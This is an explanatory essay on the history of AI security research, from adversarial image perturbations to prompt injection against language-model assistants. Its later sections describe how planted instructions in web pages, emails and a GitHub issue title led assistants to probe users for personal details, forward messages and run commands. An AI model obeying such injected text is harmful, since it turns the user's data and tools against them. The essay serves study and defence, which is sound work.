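# How views on AI security shifted from adversarial examples to LLM agents

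## How the study of adversarial examples began

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. It is best known for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately designed to make a model err. For about ten years after 2013, most of the work concerned images altered too slightly for a person to notice, and many people, including some in the field, doubted that this had much to do with how anyone attacks a working system. The debate changed once companies connected large language models to email, web browsers and files. An attacker could then plant instructions in text that a model would read, an attack called prompt injection, and ordinary security teams recognised the problem.

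An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a row of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green, blue), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes a score for every label and picks the highest. Training gradually adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its error on labelled pictures, which is measured by a formula called the loss. An attacker can use the same calculus to change the picture instead, keeping the weights fixed and increasing the loss. The direction that increases the loss fastest is called the gradient, and the change to the picture is called the perturbation. Researchers usually limit the perturbation's size with a norm bound, such as a rule that no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range.

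### Blind spots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking for the smallest perturbation that would push a picture into a wrong label of their choosing. For a picture $x$ with $n$ values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, the problem is:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

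Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it. They minimised $c$ times the size of $r$ plus the loss measured against the wrong label $l$, and searched for a value of $c$ at which the network classified the result as $l$. This worked for every network and every picture they tried. They got AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, to label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

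More strangely, the altered pictures could also fool other networks. The researchers altered digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until one network got all of them wrong. They then gave the same digits to a smaller network that had not been used to make them, and it got 20.3% wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, stronger than the perturbations (0.065), caused the smaller network no errors.

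Adversarial images still transferred between networks trained on different data, but the effect was weaker, and it was inconsistent for the smallest perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained a network on each half. Images made for the first network raised the second's error from about 2% to only 5.9%. Enlarging the same perturbations to a size of 0.1 raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that strength.

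In "Intriguing properties of neural networks," Christian Szegedy and his colleagues had no settled explanation for adversarial examples. They guessed that these were extremely improbable points that nonetheless lie next to almost every picture, as rational numbers lie next to every real number. They also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. Multiplying their eight figures gives a bound of roughly 790,000 for the whole network, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples. They pointed out that a small bound would have guaranteed that no such examples exist, and people who want provable robustness still work from that idea.

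### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the rational-numbers picture and offered something much simpler. Take a model that only computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Add a perturbation $\eta$ and the score becomes $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. If no input may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to move every input by exactly $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way:

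$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The bound $\varepsilon$ stays the same however large the picture is, while the shift in the score grows with $n$.

For illustration, if $\varepsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.1$ and a small photograph has 150,528 inputs, the score moves by about 105. If each input changes by the same amount but in a random direction, and all the weights have magnitude 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.27, nearly four hundred times less. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate perturbation can do. The 105 means nothing on its own, because a real classifier's answer changes only if the shift exceeds the gap between the right label's score and the next one.

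Deep networks are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them, because engineers build them from parts that are close to linear and therefore easy to train. If so, one can treat the loss as linear around a given picture and read off the best perturbation in a single step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the picture. They called this the fast gradient sign method. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, it changed how GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time, labelled a photograph. On MNIST they used a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits, and a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence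 of 97.6%.

This attack takes so little compute that it can be run during training. In adversarial training, half the loss comes from normal pictures and half from pictures newly perturbed against the network's current weights. This cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error on normal digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random noise instead left the error on adversarial examples at 86% or more. The 17.9% figure measures resistance to only one weak attack, because the network was tested on the same kind of one-step examples it had trained on. When it still misclassified an adversarial example, its confidence averaged 81.4%.

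On the linear view, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task and so share weaknesses. There is decent evidence for this. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A deliberately non-linear classifier agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that the linear view leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

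Neither paper discusses security much. Szegedy and colleagues describe no attacker, and are troubled that a network that does so well on new pictures can fail on near-copies of them. Goodfellow and colleagues, in their 2014 paper, mention an "adversary" only as the imaginary opponent in a training game. They concluded that classifiers have not learned the concepts behind their labels and have built a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on ordinary data. The "harnessing" in their title refers to using adversarial examples to improve accuracy on the test set.

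### Spam and malware came earlier

Other researchers had been attacking classifiers for a decade by 2014, with actual criminals in mind. Battista Biggio, of the University of Cagliari, made this point in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote at the security conference RAID, with a slide titled "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!" (Biggio, 2025). He dates the first work to 2004 and 2005, when researchers found ways to evade linear spam filters.

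Biggio's own example is a spam filter that adds up a weight for each suspicious or reassuring word and labels the email spam if the total is positive. One message contains "start" (+2) and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" (+1 each), for a total of +6. The spammer respells two words as "st4rt" and "b4ng", which have no weight in the filter, so the total falls to +3. Then the spammer adds "campus", a word typical of the recipient's legitimate mail, with a weight of −4. The total is now −1 and the email goes through. The arithmetic is the same as in $\varepsilon m n$, except that a reader can see every change, which doesn't matter to the spammer.

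In early 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy beat a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files in only 0.025% of cases, against 50% for a linear one. They attributed the robustness to the non-linearity. Later that year Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade such a detector by following its gradient. They limited the size of the perturbation and minimised the detector's "malicious" score within that limit. For PDFs, that meant adding keywords to the file. They also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who trains a substitute detector on 100 files of their own and attacks that. A year later Šrndić and Laskov used this gradient attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

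Biggio therefore calls the 2014 conference version of Szegedy's paper an independent rediscovery. The dates support this for gradient-based evasion, which Biggio's group had also tried on MNIST digits, altering 3s so that they were classified as 7s. Later image research mostly adopted the fixed budget for changes used in the 2013 malware work, rather than Szegedy's search for the smallest possible change. Szegedy and colleagues added the demonstration that imperceptible changes could fool the large deep networks that had just begun to generate wide excitement. This attracted many researchers, mostly from machine learning rather than security.

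### The record of defences

For years, researchers did a poor job of checking defences against adversarial examples, even though this should in principle be easy. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that "if you can train your model, you can attack your model," since both take only gradient descent.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradient, usually without their designers intending it. Attacks that follow the gradient then failed, even though the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the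 other partly. They cite Biggio's 2013 paper alongside Szegedy's, which is probably as fair a way as any to settle the dispute over which came first.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes in jumps, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. The designers had combined their encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone, in the version of Madry and colleagues, kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Both defences that survived relied on adversarial training.

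They proposed adaptive attacks as the remedy, meaning attacks designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. A defender has to show that no attack works, which is harder than finding one that does.

Six years later, some researchers had still not learned the lesson. Carlini gave the talk on 21 July 2024 at a gathering of AI safety researchers, according to the organisers' account, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). It included a live demonstration against a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on normal images. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack, accuracy on the sample rose to 100%, which should have been a warning sign. Carlini then flipped one sign in the code, so that the attack stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

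The talk doesn't name the defence, but the details match SABRE, the subject of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024). The SABRE team released four versions of its code, and Carlini broke each with an edit of about one line; the last edit was a minus sign, which cut accuracy to 4%. The team conceded the main point in its reply, saying that it had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against SABRE itself for future work.

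Carlini acknowledged that a bad paper proves little about a field, so the talk also covered the best results. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks from 2020, had risen steadily until that year and then levelled off, after about nine thousand papers on the subject.

### Image robustness in 2026

Progress on adversarial robustness is still more or less flat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of normal images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack when each colour value can change by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the best model scores 78.80% on normal images and 62.12% under attack, with changes limited to half that size. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% and 91.0% on normal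 images from the two datasets, so the robust models are also less accurate when there is no attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Part of the reason may be that researchers moved on. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a field that has turned to language models after slow progress even on "toy" problems such as robust image classification.

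Adding more data and compute does not look promising either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of provably robust networks, cites a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The trend fitted to such runs levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many.

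All these scores are also upper bounds on true robustness because, as Biggio notes, a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Certified methods provide a lower bound by limiting how much the network can magnify any change, a limit Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified networks to billions of parameters. One earlier method it uses for comparison classifies 71.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly and is provably robust on 49.0% when the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 108/255. That is about a quarter of the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.

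Making a classifier robust also does not make it judge images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Four leading robust models predicted a person's choice no better than chance (48.6–51.3%), while the majority view of other people predicted it about 86% of the time. This was a harsh test, because the images were made to fool the models being tested. On the same images, 17 robust models that were not used to make them agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so Goodfellow's complaint about the Potemkin village still applies in a milder form.

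Nearly all of these image experiments share a threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker has a full copy of the model and may change any pixel but, for no clear reason, must keep each change tiny. Carlini conceded in the talk that this problem may have been too hard, and said of the field's stock example, a cat that a classifier mistakes for guacamole, "This is not a real threat." The argument for studying it anyway is that an adversary tests the worst case, so a model that someone cannot make fail on purpose will not fail by chance either.

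Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, list robustness in general, robustness against the worst case and robustness against practical attacks as separate aims. The image experiments are strong evidence about the worst case, since harmful perturbations exist for almost any picture and any ordinary network, and finding them takes little computation. But the experiments don't show whether anyone with money at stake would bother to use them. Spammers do try to fool filters, but their emails only need to stay readable and don't have to look unaltered. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked image researchers exactly which attacker they had in mind.

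## Why critics said image attacks had little to do with real security

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the literature on defences and found that well over fifty papers shared one set of rules. The attacker receives a random picture, may alter it within a norm bound, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. Many of these papers promised better security, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system that anyone would have reason to attack this way. Four of the five critics worked at Google Brain, and one was Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method four years earlier. They didn't extend the criticism to older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had started from real attackers.

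### Five kinds of attacker

Their main tool was a list of what an attacker might be free to submit, with a plausible crime for each entry.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
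| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Walking past guards and face-recognition cameras in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Whether an attacker needs to hide a change depends on who else will see it. People watching a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with heavy cropping or a recording of somebody's television. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original for anyone to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually succeed with a visible one.

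A norm bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. If you shift a photograph sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will see the difference, yet most of its pixel values change and the perturbation is large by any of the usual norms.

### The stop sign

To justify their work, defence researchers often described an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that this attacker could knock the sign over. Doing so takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works, whatever the light or viewing angle, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not transfer to the model in the car. Wind also blows signs over, so the car's designers have to cope with missing signs even if no one attacks.

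An attacker has a reason to alter a stop sign subtly instead of knocking it down, since somebody will soon put a fallen sign back up, while an altered one might stay in place for months. But this doesn't justify the norm bound, because stickers that pass for graffiti would last just as long. The best-known experiment with physical stop signs used conspicuous changes.

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to perturb it. The attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack. This works against any classifier that makes errors, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes it easier. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, had posted many successful examples on Twitter.

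Gilmer and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, then the best defence on MNIST digits. Nobody had broken it within its norm bound of 0.3. When the attacker could change the background freely but not the digit, the network's robustness fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled the network after a median of six tries, with no access to the model.

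### The case for small perturbations

An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small perturbations will also fail against any attacker who knows as much about it and has more freedom. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore a necessary test, though the MNIST experiment shows that passing it is not enough. The test is also convenient, because a tiny change doesn't affect the correct label and nobody has to check the altered pictures by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues had chosen it in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 Goodfellow and the other critics agreed that the solutions had not carried over. Researchers had produced the best defences by training directly for the measure they used to score them, and these defences didn't seem to help against other kinds of change.

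Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, and the paper includes his dissent. The others argued that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether different models share them. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but those images fool most undefended models.

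On this view, whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose a fraction $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, and a defence loses $a$ percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones. If all errors matter equally, the defence pays off when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

In one comparison that Goodfellow cited, the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy on attacked inputs for every point it lost on other inputs. The undefended model was therefore the better choice when fewer than 7.1% of inputs were attacks.

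Goodfellow added in a footnote that small perturbations can be worth studying as basic research, which may matter for security later. That claim is reasonable, but much more modest than the "major security concern" claimed in some defence papers.

### What practitioners reported

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten answered poisoning, six model theft, and two adversarial examples. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered stop signs, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

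The paper's headline result contains a similar slip. According to the introduction, 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools to secure their models, but the results section gives 22 of 25 because it excludes three government bodies that had not answered properly. The second figure is probably right, since it matches the paper's table, though both are nearly nine in ten.

The ranking is weak evidence about risk. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst was more worried about malware and targeted fraudulent emails, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". That remark is better evidence of how the analyst's team spent its time than of whether the attacks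 would work.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had seen anyone circumvent an AI system at work. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described something that was clearly an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion and two described poisoning. In one poisoning case, staff who labelled training data sabotaged the labels because they feared losing their jobs to automation. In one evasion case, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. In the other two, driverless cars misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

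Without those two cases, the rate falls to about 2%. Nine further replies were too vague to classify, and if all nine referred to real attacks, the rate would be about 10%. The remaining ten described data breaches or ordinary intrusions, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a robustness toolkit, so their respondents may have been unusually alert to attacks on AI systems.

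The same group, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), then surveyed 271 practitioners in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Computing exact gradients requires the model's weights and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. Attacks that need only the model's answers were possible against 34.6% of respondents.

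Even these attacks often require an unusual number of queries. Eight of the eleven that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000, and only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. Most allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000. An attacker without the model's weights can also develop the attack on a substitute model, as Biggio's group did in 2013.

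### Looking for gradients in the wild

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of actual attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, and they found no incident that involved gradients. A keyword search is a weak test, since a journalist describing such an attack might use neither term.

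Their second, better source was a security company that gave them data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and referred them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. The others were unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a company having a new logo.

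The 100 pages contained simple tricks. Phishers had blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used such methods for decades against software that reads text in images, and the methods could still confuse a modern detector.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The researchers examined only pages the detector was unsure about. Gradient attacks often produce confident mistakes, as they did in the 2014 digit experiment, and a phishing page confidently passed as harmless would never have reached the analysts. It is also impossible to tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they would have to ask the attacker. In a 2023 talk with the same title as the paper, they asked whether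 real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

They also described how Facebook blocks spam, drawing on the company's own experience. The first layer of defence looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content, and this is where the deep networks that researchers like to attack are mainly used. An attacker who sends thousands of automated queries is likely to fail at the first layer, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them.

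Few researchers were studying real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that 88 of 1,549 were on adversarial machine learning. Of those 88, 63% used images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% included experiments on a real system. One would expect the most interest in actual attackers at security conferences.

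Researchers also tended to judge an attack's efficiency by counting queries, which leaves out labour. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning pair used 320 queries and finished on the 42nd day. A contestant working alone came third with 608 queries but needed 12 days. The contest rewarded low query counts, so it can't show which method a criminal would prefer, but someone paying wages might well choose the faster one.

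### A gradient attack on Gmail

The strongest counterexample to the critics comes from Google. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the software that checks Gmail attachments. Scanning every file thoroughly would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type and sends it to a suitable scanner. Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file, helps identify the type. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner built for another file type, without having to fool the PDF scanner.

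Google had published the same Magika weights it used in Gmail, so anyone could compute the model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues used the gradients to find the bytes that most affected Magika's output, and changed only bytes that could be changed without breaking the file, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file formats.

The 90% figure applies only to Magika. To test Gmail as a whole, the researchers used one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus programs already missed it. They removed ".pdf" from its name, since Gmail also uses file extensions, and emailed it to another of their own accounts. It arrived and opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On some other systems, the victim might have had to restore the extension first.

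This attack would fall under what Gilmer and colleagues call content-constrained input. No person inspects the bytes, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small. Nasr and colleagues counted the changes mainly as a measure of difficulty. The attack therefore supports the critics' view of norm bounds, but it also shows that using gradients can be the easy way to attack when a company publishes the weights it relies on.

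Retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret cut the attack's success rate to 35% with ten changed bytes, but an attacker could raise it much of the way back by training several substitute models. The researchers developed a stronger defence, which Google deployed. Against it, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues still knew of very few cases of real attackers using gradients to do harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view of systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model and have little freedom to alter its inputs. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real attacks, so it adds no new evidence on that point.

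### Attacks that nobody noticed

All these records depend on someone recognising an attack and reporting it. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers had no way to detect attacks on their models. A successful evasion can look like any other mistake, as the two driverless-car cases suggest, and a company that recognises one may choose not to report it. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues could gather only 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones they collected. Published accounts usually left out details of the company and its system that would help explain the attacker's motives.

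The critics' argument about effort still holds despite this problem, because phishers who can succeed by blurring a logo have little reason to do anything harder. Their claim about how rarely attackers use gradients is less certain. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues tried to measure, on a scale from 1 to 100, how easily practitioners would detect an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to analyse.

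## Attacks on deployed language models and the entry of security practitioners

A large language model takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To build an email assistant on such a model, a developer writes standing instructions $s$. When a user makes a request $u$ about an email $d$, the software joins the three together and the model computes

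$$P(\text{next token} \mid s, u, d)$$

A language model receives commands and data through the same channel. Products label the parts of the input, and developers train models to obey text under some labels and not others. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that well-written software also prevents the text of an email from changing the email's label. But the model may still follow an instruction in text labeled as data.

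Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give a harmless example. A user asks an assistant to summarise an invoice for 500 dollars, and the sender has added an instruction to report the total as 50. The software copies the whole invoice into the model's input, the model treats the added instruction as part of its task, and the user reads that the bill is 50 dollars. If the assistant can also send email, the sender might instead add an instruction to email a copy of the invoice to a stranger. The model's output would then include a command to the mail program, which would carry it out with the user's permissions.

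*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, described the general attack pattern. Untrusted input enters a system and passes through a component that an attacker can manipulate, and the result goes to a tool that takes actions. Lynch and Harang, who work on NVIDIA's AI red team (a group that attacks its own company's systems to find flaws), told developers to assume that injection will succeed and to be careful about which tools they connect.

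Whether a sentence counts as an attack depends on what the user wanted. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An assistant that sends the report has followed an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to do what the document says. The correct label for an altered photograph of a cat, however, is "cat" regardless of who is asking.

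Prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and wants output that the developer meant the model to refuse. In the interview *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Holterhoff and Willison discuss how often people confuse the two. Keeping a model from saying offensive things is content moderation, whereas prompt injection is a security problem because a stranger's email could make the model leak private data.

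### Plain sentences instead of gradients

The attackers in these examples, like the spammer on Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 list, don't have to keep their changes to the input small. They don't need the model's weights either, because the attack is an instruction in ordinary language and the model is good at following such instructions.

Attackers often don't need to hide the sentence. Chang and colleagues examined six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and in five of them the planted text was visible to anyone who opened the source. They chose the six for variety, so this is weak evidence of what is typical. Attackers who want to hide text can use formatting, such as a comment in a web page's code that the browser doesn't display.

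Gradients are still useful for attacking models. Stanford's *AI security*, a lecture in a general computer security course, includes an attack on models that read both pictures and text. The attack uses Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method to find a small change to a picture that steers the model's answer. Chen and colleagues, however, leave gradient attacks out of their main threat model because outsiders usually don't have the model's weights, and because such attacks on text tend to produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

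### The comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was supposed to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction instead. The next day Simon Willison, a software developer who had helped create the web framework Django, named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers had known about since the 1990s. The company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

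SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting a visitor's username into the middle of it. A visitor can then enter a "name" containing a punctuation mark that ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the table. The database runs both. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the command $q$ with a blank where the name belongs, and send the name $d$ separately:

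$$\text{result} = \text{run}(\text{parse}(q),\, d)$$

The database parses the command before it reads the name, so nothing in $d$ can become a command. A language model has no equivalent step, and what it does depends on $s$, $u$ and $d$ together.

Willison at first hoped that AI companies would offer something like parameterised prompts. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already took instructions and text as separate inputs, and that injection still worked on it. Four days after naming the problem, Willison explained in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) why the usual remedies don't work against it. SQL injection exploits a mistake in syntax, which a programmer can correct, but ordinary language has no formal syntax to enforce. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, people will search for the other 1%, and anyone who can write a sentence can try. Each new version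 of a model might also interpret old prompts differently and reopen a hole. By April 2023 Willison thought that a clean separation between instructions and text was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks has become dangerous. David C wrote the article after noticing that many colleagues with a background in web security assumed the attacks were alike. People who believe this will expect a complete fix and may buy a product that promises one. David C prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language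 models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage an attack can do.

The comparison with SQL injection therefore helps explain what causes prompt injection but is misleading about how to fix it. It probably did more than any experiment to make the problem familiar, because web developers could understand it quickly, and ten years of papers on imperceptible perturbations had given them nothing as easy to grasp.

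### From pranks to other people's data

The early attacks were mostly jokes. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly got it to threaten the American president. They wrote to the bot directly, and the main harm was to the company's reputation.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described attacks in which the user is innocent and the malicious instructions come from a web page or email that the model retrieves. They named this indirect prompt injection. An attacker could reach a stranger's assistant without direct access to it and use whatever tools it had. They pointed out that this required less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning and hardly any knowledge of the model, which gave criminals a practical reason to try it.

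The researchers tested a real product, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They put instructions in hidden comments on pages stored on their own computer, so no member of the public was at risk. In one session, the instructions told the assistant to find out the user's name without arousing suspicion, but did not specify how. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, and Bing Chat moved on to questions about work and pen names. Bing Chat also followed jailbreak instructions from a web page, though it would have ended the conversation if the user had typed them.

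Greshake and colleagues tested the more alarming possibilities on mock applications they had built. In one, an email assistant read a message containing planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, as a computer worm would. In another, the instructions survived a restart because the assistant had saved them to its memory. Every tool in these applications returned prepared content, and unrelated requests had no effect. An attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

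These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, which was new information in February 2023. Greshake and colleagues reported examples without success rates, so their paper doesn't show how often an attack would work on a product in normal use or whether anyone would attempt it.

### An issue title on GitHub

The best-documented real incident happened three years later and involved Cline, a coding assistant. Its makers develop it publicly on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues. The software copied each issue's title into the model's prompt, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

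The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days and reported it on 1 January 2026. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists several more attempts to reach the company, none of which got a useful answer. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

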